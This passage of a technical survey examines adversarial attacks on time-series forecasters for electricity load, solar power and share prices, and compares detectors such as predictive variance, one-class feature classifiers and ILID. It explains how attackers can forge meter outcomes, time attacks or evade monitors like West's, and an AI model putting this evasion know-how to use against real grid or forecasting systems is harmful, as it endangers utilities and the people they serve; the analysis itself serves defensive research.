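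High predictive variance has the opposite effect in this check, where it widens the interval and makes an alarm less likely. This suited Uber, whose earlier forecasting model gave no uncertainty estimate and caused many false alarms on holidays. But an attack that raises the variance may trigger the early alarm and weaken the later check.

The three-reading forecaster shows how much damage the later check can miss. The attack moved its forecast to 2.46 kW when the true value was 2.20 kW, more than doubling the error. With the total variance of 0.0551 from the earlier example, the 95% interval runs from 2.00 to 2.92 kW, so the true value is still well inside it. A check on the average error over many forecasts would be more sensitive, particularly if the attacker always pushes forecasts in the same direction.

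The later check also requires that the recorded outcome has not been tampered with. In Chen and colleagues' attack on load forecasters, the attacker altered temperature data but not the electricity meters, so the utility could still compare its forecast with the real load. An attacker who controls the meters can report a value inside the interval and make a bad forecast look accurate. Adding another anomaly detector that reads the same forged data may not help. Tariq (2022) found in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* that small FGSM and PGD changes to sensor data could reduce the performance of leading detectors to as low as 0%.

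Forging the outcome still constrains the attacker, because each reported outcome becomes part of the next input. In the three-reading example, any reported value from 2.00 to 2.92 kW would pass the check, but that value also becomes the newest reading in the next window. The attacker therefore has to keep forging values that look plausible as outcomes and still do damage as inputs.

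## Detectors that use input features or disagreement between forecasts

An alarm can use a threshold on any score, not just predictive variance. Some detectors check the input window for unusual features without using the forecaster. Others run the forecaster on several shortened versions of the window and check whether the forecasts agree. Both kinds should catch some attacks that leave the variance almost unchanged. Their published detection rates are often above 90%, but nobody appears to have compared these detectors with predictive variance on the same attacks.

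### Features of the input window

In the three-reading example, FGSM raised the epistemic variance by only 3% but made the window much rougher, changing it from (2.0, 2.2, 2.4) to (2.1, 2.1, 2.5). The difference between the two hourly steps rose from 0 to 0.4 kW, the largest change possible with ε = 0.1 kW. A detector that measured this roughness would get a strong signal on a smooth series such as temperature, but probably a weak one on household power, which often jumps without an attack.

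*Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks* (Santana, Silva and colleagues, 2021) used input features to protect forecasts of solar power at a Brazilian university. The forecasters were an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters only to past readings. For each window, the detector computes 11 features, including the mean, median, standard deviation, and measures of regularity such as entropy and the Hurst exponent, which describes how strongly trends persist.

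A one-class classifier then classifies the features as normal or abnormal. It trains only on clean windows, so the operator needs no examples of attacks. Santana and colleagues tried two such classifiers. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the clean windows and flags anything outside it. Local Outlier Factor (LOF) flags a window if clean windows are much sparser around it than around its neighbors.

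The attacker in this experiment had much of the training data but no access to the forecaster, so the attacker computed FGSM perturbations on a substitute logistic regression. The detectors' average F1 score was close to 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and the detection rate. The SVM had the higher F1 overall, but LOF detected more attacks and had the higher F1 against weak ones.

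An F1 of 90% is less impressive when attacks are common, and two of the three attack schedules altered about half of the windows. With half the windows attacked, a detector that flagged every window would have an F1 of 67%. If precision and the detection rate are both 90% in that setting, the false-alarm rate is 10%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, F1 would fall to about 2% if only one window in 1,000 were attacked.

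The substitute may also have made detection easier. In a logistic regression with a single output, the gradient for any window has either one fixed pattern of signs or its exact opposite, so the detector would have had only two different perturbations to detect. An attacker with access to the LSTM's gradients could produce many more.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) combined outlier detection with measures of information and chaos to detect attacks on classifiers, not forecasters. It reported up to 97% accuracy in detecting FGSM and BIM attacks. *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023) reported that this method gave results on only 72 of 85 datasets because its features failed on the other 13.

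Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar replaced those features with ones from a recurrence plot, an image that shows the absolute difference between every pair of readings in a series. A perturbation appears in the plot as small specks. Standard image operations can enlarge or remove them, which changes an attacked plot more than a clean one. The detector summarizes the original plot and two processed versions with two numbers each, and a one-class SVM uses the six numbers to detect attacks. The detector worked on all 85 datasets and outperformed the 2020 method against FGSM, BIM and two stronger iterative attacks.

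On the two datasets whose features are shown, attacked series also looked different from series with random noise of equal strength. Predictive variance did not reliably separate attacks from noise in Dera and colleagues' experiment. A one-class SVM trained on clean data could still flag both kinds of series as outliers, so an operator would need another step to tell an attack from a noisy sensor.

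Recurrence plots also cannot reveal an attack that adds the same amount to every reading, because the differences between readings stay the same. FGSM makes this kind of change when raising any reading in the forecaster's window would raise the forecast.

### Repairing the input after an alarm

After a detector flags a window, the operator still needs a forecast. Santana and colleagues replace the flagged window with the most recent one the detector accepted. The table gives the RMSE in watts with and without this replacement, using LOF as the detector.

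| Severity (ε) | LSTM, no detector | LSTM, LOF | TCN, no detector | TCN, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,370 | not reported | 1,388 | not reported |
| 0.05 | 2,466 | 2,427 | 4,539 | 2,009 |
| 0.10 | 4,357 | 2,116 | 3,161 | 1,719 |
| 0.15 | 6,427 | 2,162 | 11,262 | 1,662 |
| 0.20 | 8,213 | 2,146 | 14,746 | 1,687 |

The repair removes most of the error caused by strong attacks, but it barely helps the LSTM at ε = 0.05. From ε = 0.10 upward, the repaired LSTM's error stays near 2,100 W however strong the attack is, so much of the remaining error probably comes from forecasting from an out-of-date window. False alarms add the same kind of error, but Santana and colleagues do not report the error on unattacked data with the detector switched on.

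The repair would probably work less well against a long attack. In the grouped schedule, each attack covered only three or four windows, or about an hour of readings. After six hours of continuous attack, the forecaster would be using a morning window to predict the afternoon. An attacker who only wanted outdated forecasts could trigger the alarm on purpose.

In *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020) replace only the suspicious meter readings. They simulated a power network with 109 customers, whose smart meters supply data to an LSTM that forecasts total load. An auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, estimates each meter's reading from the full set of readings. If a reading differs from its estimate by more than any reading did in the training data, the detector treats the meter as compromised and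 uses the estimate instead. It repeats this process many times, leaving out a random share of the data each time.

The attacker knew how the detector worked and could change readings by up to 20%. With 40% of the meters under attack, the mean squared error of the forecasts rose from 0.126 to 0.921. The best repair settings, which left out 10% of the data in each pass, brought the error down to 0.267, but with 20% left out, the same method gave errors between 0.760 and 0.994. Zhou, Canady and colleagues report errors after repair but no detection rates.

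*Breaking Boundaries* (Ilbert and Zhang, 2023) uses a classifier to decide when to repair a window and a second network, the denoiser, to remove the perturbation. Its LSTM forecasts hourly call volumes at 100 base stations in Milan from the readings one, two and 24 hours earlier. The attacker uses ten steps of PGD and can change any one or two of these readings, or all three. The forecaster trains on clean data and the attacker alters only the test inputs, although the paper calls the attack data poisoning.

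Unlike a one-class detector, this classifier trains on examples of the attack, which make up half of its training windows. It still flags about 39% of clean windows, which would make it useless as an alarm. Ilbert and Zhang attribute these false positives to the high natural variability of the data.

The classifier is more useful for deciding when to run the denoiser, because unnecessary denoising does little harm. On clean data, the full system had a mean squared error of 0.0188, compared with 0.0173 for the undefended forecaster and 0.0509 for a forecaster trained on attacked windows, a common alternative. On attacked data, the full system's error was as low as about 40% of the error of the forecaster trained on attacked windows, but the latter did better against some strong attacks, mainly those that changed all three readings.

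Detection became harder when the attacker changed all three readings. Ilbert and Zhang suggest that this is because the classifier relies on quantities such as the difference between two readings, while changing all three mostly shifts the whole window up or down. Recurrence plots are also poor at detecting such shifts.

### Comparing forecasts from parts of the window

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* presents ILID, a detector for large pretrained forecasters that accept inputs of any length. Such forecasters are often available only through a paid service, so the operator cannot inspect or retrain them. ILID needs only their forecasts:

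1. Split the window into shorter series, for example one with the odd-numbered readings and one with the even-numbered readings.
2. Run the forecaster on each shorter series.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between each pair of forecasts and average the results.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is below a threshold set on clean windows.

The attacker optimizes the perturbation for the full window, so parts of it may push the forecasts in different directions. Clean windows should give similar forecasts because every second reading is usually enough to show the daily pattern and the trend.

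The experiments used three forecasters. TimeGPT is a commercial service, TimeLLM adapts a language model to numerical series, and TimesFM is a model that Google trained on 100 billion readings. The three datasets contain hourly readings of the oil temperature of electricity transformers in China and of electricity consumption in northern Illinois and Romania. The main attack was a black-box method that estimates the gradient's direction from the forecaster's outputs. For TimeGPT, the table gives the range over three ways of splitting the window.

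| Forecaster | Data | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | Transformers | 0–4.5% | 97.0–100% |
| TimeGPT | Illinois | 0.7–5.2% | 95.5–99.3% |
| TimeGPT | Romania | 0% | 92.7–96.3% |
| TimeLLM | Transformers | 7.2% | 91.3% |
| TimeLLM | Illinois | 3.5% | 99.1% |
| TimeLLM | Romania | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| TimesFM | Transformers | 2.9% | 98.1% |
| TimesFM | Illinois | 3.9% | 99.0% |
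| TimesFM | Romania | 0% | 100% |

ILID also detected white-box attacks on TimesFM in tests on the Illinois data. It caught every FGSM and BIM attack and 99% of PGD attacks, with the same false-alarm rate of 3.9%. For a detector that uses a normally distributed uncertainty score to match the PGD result, attacks would have to raise the score by about four standard deviations. No published result suggests that the variance of an individual forecast rises that much.

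The false-alarm rates are less convincing. Seven of the 15 rates summarized in the table exceed their targets of 0.7% to 1.5%, partly because of how ILID sets its threshold. With 100 clean windows, it uses the second-lowest correlation as the threshold and counts this as a 1% false-alarm rate. But a new clean window has two chances in 101 of falling below that value, so the expected rate is about 2%. The test sets are also small. The zero rate for TimeGPT in Romania comes from 82 clean windows and is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At a false-alarm rate of 3.9% and one attack per 1,000 windows, only about one alarm in 40 would come from an attack.

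The choice of similarity measure matters more than *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* suggests. Pearson correlation compares only the shapes of two forecasts, so it equals 1 even if one forecast is 50 MW above the other at every step. In one test on the Illinois data, replacing it with a measure based on the distance between the forecasts reduced the share of attacks ILID missed from 6.8% to 1.0% and its false alarms from 1.0% to zero. Correlation also needs forecasts of several steps, so it would not work with the one-step forecasters in Dera and colleagues' experiment.

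The paper reports that about 30% of the undetected attacks did not make the forecast worse. Others made it much worse, including one on the Illinois data that raised the mean absolute error from 0.406 to 1.245.

The paper also tests an attack that alters only 40% of the readings. ILID missed 1.0% of these attacks, compared with 1.9% when the attacker altered every reading. This is probably because each altered reading carries more of the perturbation, so dropping some of them changes the forecast more. The attacker did not try to keep the forecasts from the shorter series consistent with each other, so this is a weak test of ILID against an attacker who knows the detector.

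ILID also costs more than checking a variance because each window needs several extra forecasts. The TimeGPT plan used in the experiments allowed 10,000 requests a month for $99. If ILID split each window into four, an hourly series would need about 3,650 requests a month, so the plan would cover only two series.

### Altered inputs and sampled weights

ILID and Monte Carlo dropout both measure disagreement between forecasts. Dropout, like Bayes by Backprop and ensembles, varies the weights for a fixed input window, so the forecasts disagree when the training data leave the response to that window uncertain. ILID varies the window instead, and its forecasts disagree when different parts of the window support different predictions.

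For example, suppose a forecaster extends the latest trend with the formula ŷ = 2 × newest − previous. The last four hourly readings are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 kW, so the forecast is 2.4 kW. The odd-numbered readings (2.0 and 2.2) also give 2.4 kW, and the even-numbered ones (2.1 and 2.3) give 2.5 kW. This 0.1 kW gap isn't a sign of an attack, because the even-numbered series ends an hour later and forecasts an hour further ahead.

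With ε = 0.1 kW, an attacker who wants a higher forecast raises the newest reading to 2.4 kW and lowers the one before it to 2.1 kW. The forecast rises to 2.7 kW. The odd-numbered readings give a forecast of 2.2 kW and the even-numbered ones 2.7 kW, widening the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.5 kW. If both weights are equally and independently uncertain, the epistemic variance rises by only 0.4%. In this case, comparing forecasts from the two sets of readings reveals an attack that varying the weights would almost certainly miss.

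If the forecaster instead averages the four readings, the attacker would raise them all by 0.1 kW, which raises the forecast by 0.1 kW. The averages of the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings rise by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.1 kW. Disagreement between parts of the window reveals an attack only if the forecaster responds differently to different parts of the perturbation.

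Changing the input works with forecasters that output a single number and whose weights the operator cannot access. However, a genuine short event can also cause disagreement between the forecasts. For example, if a factory runs a large machine for a single hour, only one of the shorter series will contain that reading.

### Which attacks each detector should catch

Roughness features and ILID should both detect perturbations that alternate between raising and lowering readings better than most variance estimates do. An exact epistemic variance could also increase sharply under these perturbations, as in the earlier example with two correlated weights, but the usual approximations miss much of that increase.

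A shift of the whole window is harder for all of these detectors to catch. It does not change roughness features or comparisons between parts of the window, and the mean or median helps only if the shift takes the window outside its usual range for the time of day. Checking meters against each other, as Zhou, Canady and colleagues do, could reveal a shift at a few meters, because the rest would still show the true level. This check would fail if the attacker shifted every meter plausibly.

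Variance may still have an advantage when an attacker alters an input that rarely changed in training. As the rainfall example showed, a poorly constrained weight can make forecasts from different weights disagree. ILID could miss this attack if the altered rainfall looked the same in every shorter series. A one-class detector could catch it only if its features included rainfall.

An attacker could also replay a window recorded on another day. Its readings are real, so its features are normal and its parts give consistent forecasts. The variance would be normal too if the training data contained many similar windows. To catch a replay, a detector would need outside information, such as the date or a second source for the same readings.

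The published results do not show which detector is best. Santana and colleagues report F1 scores, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues report accuracy on classifiers, and *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* reports error rates for pretrained forecasters without testing another detector. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues measure how detectable their attacks are using a single detector, which examines how inputs cluster in the network's internal representation. The closest to a direct comparison is Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's test of two feature-based detectors on the same attacked series, but it involves classifiers and omits predictive variance.

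A fair comparison would also need more realistic attacks. Window-by-window attacks can give the same reading different values in overlapping windows. A system that stored past readings could detect this inconsistency without machine learning by comparing overlapping windows. Su and colleagues show that an attacker can avoid this inconsistency by combining the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading and making a single change to it. These consistent attacks still make forecasts much less accurate, and it is unclear whether feature-based detectors or ILID would catch them as often as they caught the attacks in their own tests.

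## Attacks on the predictive distribution

Su and colleagues note that early attacks on forecasters mostly adapted image attacks to raise the squared error of the forecast. With a probabilistic forecaster, an attacker can also target the spread of the forecast, which operators act on too. If a utility keeps enough reserve to cover 95% of outcomes and its forecast has a standard deviation of 0.2 kW, it holds 0.33 kW in reserve. An attacker who halves the reported standard deviation cuts the reserve to 0.16 kW and raises the chance of a shortfall from 5% to 21% without changing the mean forecast.

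Whether uncertainty rises under attack therefore depends partly on what the attacker wants to change.

### Choosing a statistic

Dang-Nhu and colleagues let the attacker choose any statistic χ of the future path y, such as the load at 6 p.m. or the return on a share after ten days. The attacker also chooses a target value t and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimize distance(E[χ(y) | x + δ], t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

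Here ε limits the overall size of the perturbation, not the change to each reading. In practice, the attack minimizes ‖δ‖ + c · distance for several values of c and keeps the best result that stays within the limit.

The choice of statistic determines whether the attacker has any reason to change the spread. The statistics Dang-Nhu and colleagues list include the payoff of a call option, which pays out only if the share price ends above an agreed level. Suppose the forecast return is normally distributed around that level with a standard deviation of 5%. The expected payoff is then about 2% of the share price. An attacker can increase it to 3% by raising the mean return by 1.8 percentage points or the standard deviation to 7.5%. The gradient combines both changes, so uncertainty might rise a lot or hardly at all.

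If the statistic is the next value itself, the attacker gains nothing from changing the spread, so any change in it is a side effect. The method also lets the attacker target the variance, E[y²] − E[y]², by estimating both expectations and their gradients, but Dang-Nhu and colleagues' experiments attack only expected returns and expected loads.

### Gradients through random samples

DeepAR makes multi-step forecasts by sampling paths, so the expected value of χ usually has no exact formula to differentiate. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare two ways to estimate its gradient from L sampled paths.

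The score-function estimator leaves the sampled paths fixed and asks how the perturbation would change their probability:

∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) Σ χ(yˡ) ∇ log q(yˡ | x + δ)

where q is the forecaster's probability density. Paths with a high χ pull the perturbation toward inputs that would make them more likely.

The reparameterization estimator instead fixes the random numbers and asks how the perturbation would move each path. It draws a standard normal number ηᵢ for each step and writes the sampled value as

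yᵢ = μ(sᵢ) + ηᵢ σ(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the hidden state. With the η values held fixed, the whole path is an ordinary differentiable function of the input. The attacker can compute the gradient of χ along each path and average the results.

The three-reading forecaster shows why the second estimator is less noisy. Suppose its forecast has a mean of 2.3 kW and a constant standard deviation of 0.2 kW, and the attacker wants the derivative of the mean with respect to the newest reading. The true value is 0.9, the weight of that reading. Reparameterization gives exactly 0.9 for every sample, because raising the reading moves each sampled value by the same amount. The score-function estimate from one sample is correct on average but has a standard deviation of 10.4. With 50 samples, the number Dang-Nhu and colleagues use in their attacks, the standard deviation is still about 1.5, and the estimate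 has the wrong sign about 27% of the time.

This example exaggerates the problem, since subtracting the mean forecast from χ would reduce the standard deviation to 0.18. The score function still does not use the information that makes reparameterization efficient, which is how χ and the network respond to small changes.

Reparameterization only works for a statistic that changes smoothly. Whether a price reaches a limit is a yes-or-no outcome, so a tiny change to a path almost never alters it and the gradient along the path is zero. The score function still works for such a statistic, but an attacker using reparameterization would need a smooth approximation of it.

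### Share prices and electricity

Dang-Nhu and colleagues first attacked an LSTM that forecasts ten daily prices of S&P 500 shares from the previous 241. They measured each change relative to the price, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker can change one price by 10% or every price by about 0.6%.

In one test, the model labeled each share "buy", "sell" or "uncertain", and the attacker tried to force a "buy" or "sell" label. At ε = 0.1, the reparameterization attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. It succeeded about 80% of the time in a variant where the model was also given the final price in advance.

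In this test, the model assigns the label "uncertain" when a 95% confidence interval for the expected return includes the decision threshold. The interval reflects the error from estimating that return with 10,000 samples, not forecast uncertainty, and would shrink with more samples. An attack that changes "uncertain" to "sell" therefore has not necessarily narrowed the predictive distribution.

A second test attacked a trading strategy that buys the shares with the highest forecast returns and sells those with the lowest. With ten shares on each side and a ten-day horizon, the strategy earned about 1% without an attack. It lost money under an attack with ε = 0.016, which allows a 1.6% change to one price or a 0.16% change to each of 100 prices. However, the attacker set each target by reversing the true future return around the decision threshold. A real attacker would not know that return,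 so the result is closer to a worst case than to a likely loss.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked a DeepAR model that forecasts the next 24 hours of electricity consumption from the previous 168. The attacker does not need to know future consumption, because the target for hour 18 is set at 50% above or below the model's own forecast. At ε = 1, the downward attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test windows. At ε = 0.8, the median change was about 20% for the downward attack and 15% for the upward attack. If ε measures relative change, as it does for share prices, ε = 1 allows every reading to change by about 8%.

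In the examples of the downward attack, the forecast stayed close to the original for the first few hours and dropped later. An operator who compared the early hours with actual consumption would see nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead altered whole forecast paths by rescaling them, flipping them or adding a drift. These attacks came closer to their targets than attacks on a few forecast steps did.

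Dang-Nhu and colleagues do not report the predictive variance under attack, although it can be computed from the paths their model samples. The spread of DeepAR's forecasts tends to shrink as the level of the series falls, so the downward attack may have made the forecasts look more certain as well as lower. This is an inference, but it could be tested on the same paths with almost no extra computation.

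### Attacks through other series

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* shows that an attacker can alter the forecast for a chosen series without changing that series' history, by altering a limited number of the other series forecast with it. The experiments use DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR that forecasts several related series together, on groups of ten series.

Finding the best few series to alter is a hard search problem, so the deterministic version of the attack approximates it:

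1. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation for all the series.
2. Add up the absolute changes to each series other than the target.
3. Keep the changes to the series with the largest totals and set all the others to zero.

The probabilistic version learns a distribution over perturbations and randomly selects which series to alter. It limits only the average number of altered series, so a single draw can alter more series than the limit. The table gives the weighted quantile loss (lower is better) of undefended models.

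| Series the attacker may alter | Electricity, deterministic | Electricity, probabilistic | Traffic, deterministic | Traffic, probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.464 | 0.408 |

On the electricity data, altering five other series doubled the loss under the deterministic attack and tripled it under the probabilistic one. The evidence that very sparse attacks work is weaker. The deterministic attack raised the loss by 20% when it altered one electricity series, but the margins on the clean and attacked losses, ±0.17 and ±0.21, are far larger than the difference between them. On the traffic data, the loss was slightly below its clean value when the deterministic attack altered one or three series.

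The limit on the size of each change is also generous, at half the largest past reading. If the largest reading among ten households is 2.4 kW, a home that normally uses 1 kW could appear to use 2.2 kW, which anyone monitoring that home would notice.

A detector that examines only the target's past readings cannot detect this attack, because the attack does not change those readings. The detector flags attacked windows as often as clean ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 however much damage the attack does. The feature-based detectors for solar forecasts and the recurrence plots would fail if applied only to the target series.

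The target's predictive variance can still change, because it depends on every input the forecaster uses. Suppose the three-reading forecaster also gives a weight of 0.2 to a neighbor's latest reading, and an attacker raises that reading from 1.0 to 2.2 kW. The forecast rises by 0.24 kW. With a variance of 0.001 for each weight, as before, the epistemic variance rises by 25% and the total variance by 7%.

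An operator could instead run an input detector on every series, but each additional series adds to the chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate near 1% across ten independent series, each detector's rate can be only about 0.1%. An attack that shifts one series' score by three standard deviations then has a 46% chance of detection, compared with 75% if the operator knew which series to watch. With 370 series, the chance falls to about 15%.

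The attacker needs a good model of how the series interact. In one test, *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* compared two perturbations of the same series, both meant to damage the forecast of another. The perturbation built with DeepAR, which forecasts each series separately, raised DeepVAR's loss from 0.288 to 0.322. The one built with DeepVAR itself raised it to 0.390, an increase about three times as large.

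It is unclear from the published losses whether DeepVAR's spread grew, because the quantile loss combines errors in the position and width of the predicted distribution. Measuring the spread directly would show whether variance helps detect an attack that cannot be found in the target's own inputs.

### Attacks on decisions

*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) studies attacks that target the decision an operator makes from a forecast. A Bayesian dynamic model describes a series through hidden quantities, such as its current level and trend, and updates their distribution after each reading. The operator chooses the action with the highest expected utility under the resulting forecast. The attacker alters recent readings so that another action looks best.

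Such models can include a monitor that compares each reading with the forecast made just before it. The version Naveiro uses, which Mike West proposed in 1986, computes

Hₜ = p(yₜ) / p_A(yₜ)

Vₜ = Hₜ · min(1, Vₜ₋₁)

Here p is the forecaster's predictive density and p_A is the density from an alternative model. A low Hₜ means the alternative model predicted the reading better. Vₜ accumulates evidence from consecutive surprises, and the monitor raises an alarm when Vₜ falls below a threshold.

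For example, suppose both densities are normal with the same mean, and the alternative has three times the standard deviation. A reading three standard deviations from the forecast gives H = 0.055, which triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.2. A reading two standard deviations away gives H = 0.51, so it takes three such readings in a row to trigger an alarm.

A reading only 1.5 standard deviations away gives H = 1.1, which does not count as evidence against the model, and an attacker who controls the reported values can exploit this. If the model moves its forecast 30% of the way toward each new reading, reporting a value 1.5 standard deviations above every forecast raises the next one by 0.45 standard deviations. If the predictive standard deviation stays constant, the forecast rises by nine standard deviations over 20 steps without V falling below 1. A running total of signed forecast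 errors would reveal the attack because every error has the same sign. The cumulative test described earlier, applied to these errors, would raise an alarm after seven steps.

Naveiro's attacker includes V in its objective. It chooses altered readings that change the decision while keeping the lowest value of V as high as possible. It finds them with simulated annealing, a random search that requires only the ability to compute the predictive distribution, not gradients.

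In the first example, a company is deciding whether to place an advertisement on a web page. The advertisement pays for itself if the page gets at least 105 connections at a future time, and the model forecasts about 80. The attacker adds fake connections during the last 20 time steps, which pushes the forecast above 105 without triggering the monitor. The model extends the recent trend 50 steps ahead, so raising the estimated trend by even half a connection per step would add 25 connections to the forecast.

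In the second example, a supermarket plans its weekend stock. The best order is 136 units, and the attacker wants to reduce it to 116. (Naveiro describes this as a 20% cut, but it is about 15%.) Naveiro tried two attacks that both reached 116:

- The attack that minimized the size of the changes to the data triggered the monitor.
- The attack that took the monitor into account lowered reported sales gradually over the previous three weekends, and the monitor stayed quiet.

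A small perturbation is therefore not necessarily stealthy. The examples do not show how often the monitor would fail, because Naveiro reports no detection rates. In them, the attacker is an insider who knows the model, the monitor and the operator's costs.

The stock decision can depend on the spread as well as the mean. A shop that loses much more from an empty shelf than from an unsold unit might order enough to have a 90% chance of meeting demand. For normally distributed demand, this is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. An attacker who cuts the predicted standard deviation from 20 to 10 units would reduce the order by about 13 units without changing the mean. The decision to advertise depends only on the expected number of connections, so an attacker gains nothing there by changing the spread.

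Naveiro does not report how the attacks changed the spread of the forecast distribution. In the simplest dynamic models, with normal errors of known variance, the predictive variance depends on when readings arrive and not on their values, so an alarm based on it could never detect an altered value. Naveiro's models, however, are for counts and use Poisson distributions, whose variance equals their mean. The attack on the advertisement therefore probably widened the forecast distribution, and the attack on the stock order probably narrowed it.

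### Three aims and the signal to expect

Attacks that shift the predicted mean, such as FGSM and BIM on squared error, do not change the uncertainty in a consistent direction. In Dera and colleagues' experiment, the change in uncertainty depended on the type of forecaster.

An attacker may widen the predictive distribution to make the forecast useless for planning. A utility given very wide intervals, for example, might buy reserve it does not need. The attacker may also want operators to distrust the alarm. If the attacker raises the uncertainty score by three standard deviations in one window in 20, the alarm rate rises from 1% to nearly 5%. An operator who finds that the forecasts were accurate for most alarms may raise the threshold, which would make a later attack on the mean harder to detect. No forecasting study appears to have tested this sequence.

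*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) measures deliberate widening of the predictive distribution, though not on forecasters. The attacker chooses a whole target distribution and moves the model's predictive distribution toward it. For a small Bayesian network that predicts wine quality, the target had twice the original mean and four times the variance. The attack raised the variance noticeably and increased the probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9. The same attack can therefore make a prediction both wrong and more uncertain.

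Widening the predictive distribution is harder if the noise variance is constant, because the attacker can raise only the epistemic part of the variance. In a linear regression with two inputs and ten training points, Arce and colleagues found that most of the attacks moved inputs away from the training data, and even large changes did not fully reach the target spread. In the three-reading forecaster, raising all the readings by 0.1 kW increases the total variance by only 2.5%, and doubling the variance would require readings more than twice as large. The distribution may be easier to widen in a forecaster such as DeepAR, whose noise estimate depends on the input.

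An attacker can narrow the predictive distribution to make a bad forecast look certain. Only an alarm that also triggers when uncertainty is unusually low would have a good chance of catching this. Arce and colleagues tested narrowing on a digit classifier given images of letters, which should make it uncertain. Their attacks lowered its predictive entropy, but this was harder than raising the entropy on ordinary digits.

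| Aim | Expected uncertainty signal | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the mean | Up, down or unchanged | In Dera and colleagues' forecasters, variance rose in TRUST networks but not significantly with dropout or Bayes by Backprop | The direction for most other forecasters |
| Widen the spread | Up | Arce and colleagues raised variance in wine regression and entropy in digit classification | The same effect on forecasters, and the loss of trust in alarms |
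| Narrow the spread | Down | Arce and colleagues lowered entropy on images of letters | The same effect on forecasters, and how often a low threshold would catch it |

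## When an attack leaves uncertainty low

Premise P4 fails when an attacker can damage a forecast while keeping its uncertainty low, which can happen in four ways. The attack may be too small to move the uncertainty estimate, or the type of estimate used may hardly respond to attacks. The attacker may choose a moment when the forecaster is unusually confident, or may know about the alarm and search for changes that do not set it off. The last two take planning, but even plain FGSM can go undetected if ε is small or the estimate is unresponsive.

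### Small changes and unresponsive estimates

An alarm sounds only when uncertainty crosses a threshold, so an attacker can usually shift the forecast somewhat without triggering it. The size of that shift depends on how fast the forecast moves compared with the uncertainty. In the three-reading forecaster, the upward FGSM attack shifts the forecast by 1.6ε and raises the total variance, initially 0.0546, by 0.001 × (4.4ε + 3ε²). If the alarm sounds when the variance is 10% above its clean value, the attacker can increase ε to 0.80 kW before triggering it, which moves the forecast from 2.30 to 3.58 kW.

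Few operators could use such a tight threshold, because this forecaster's variance rises by almost 30% when a household's steady load increases from 2 kW to 3 kW. Dera and colleagues' weather forecasters also made much larger errors before their variance rose significantly.

Some estimates barely respond even to large changes. Dropout and Bayes by Backprop did not respond significantly to attacks in Dera and colleagues' experiment, and a constant noise term cannot respond at all. A large training set can have a similar effect. For a Bayesian linear regression, Arce and colleagues give the predictive variance as

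xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ²

where σ² is the noise variance and Λ describes how precisely the training data determine the weights. Λ grows with the number of training points, so the epistemic term xᵀΛ⁻¹x shrinks.

The synthetic test by Arce and colleagues has two inputs with weights of −1 and 2, a noise variance of 1 and 700 training points. An input vector of length 1 has a total variance of about 1.001. Stretching it to length 10 takes it far outside the training data but raises the variance only to about 1.14. If the attacker stretches it in the direction of the weights, the forecast moves by about 20. To study attacks on uncertainty, they cut the training set to ten points, because with more data there was too little epistemic uncertainty to manipulate. In such a model, more training data improve the forecasts but make attacks harder to detect from the uncertainty.

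### Choosing the moment

An attacker who can wait until the forecaster is confident can raise its uncertainty further without being detected. Suppose clean uncertainty scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. During the most confident tenth of windows, an attack can raise the score by at least 3.6 standard deviations without being flagged. During the least confident tenth, the threshold already flags 10% of clean windows. It would flag an attack that adds half a standard deviation about 34% of the time in these windows, compared with 3.4% for the same attack at random times.

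INTARG, the timed attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, is meant to target steps where the forecaster is confident, but its printed rule picks the steps with the widest recent intervals. With a target attack rate of 10%, this is the same rule as an uncertainty alarm with a rolling threshold and a 10% false-alarm rate. That alarm would flag every step INTARG attacked, unless the perturbation narrowed the interval.

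The experiments used about two million minute-by-minute power readings from one household and about 500,000 from each of 25 homes in the Austin area. A convolutional network forecast the next minute's reading. INTARG altered fewer than 10% of the time steps, using FGSM, BIM or NI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. The comparison attack altered a similar share of steps but ignored the interval width. The table gives the results at ε = 0.05 on data scaled to between 0 and 1.

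| Data | Attack | RMSE, timed | RMSE, untimed | Detector F1, timed | Detector F1, untimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | FGSM | 0.253 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.369 |
| Household | BIM | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.248 | 0.434 |
| Household | NI-FGSM | 0.295 | 0.262 | 0.018 | 0.581 |
| Austin homes | FGSM | 0.230 | 0.098 | 0.226 | 0.279 |
| Austin homes | BIM | 0.241 | 0.100 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
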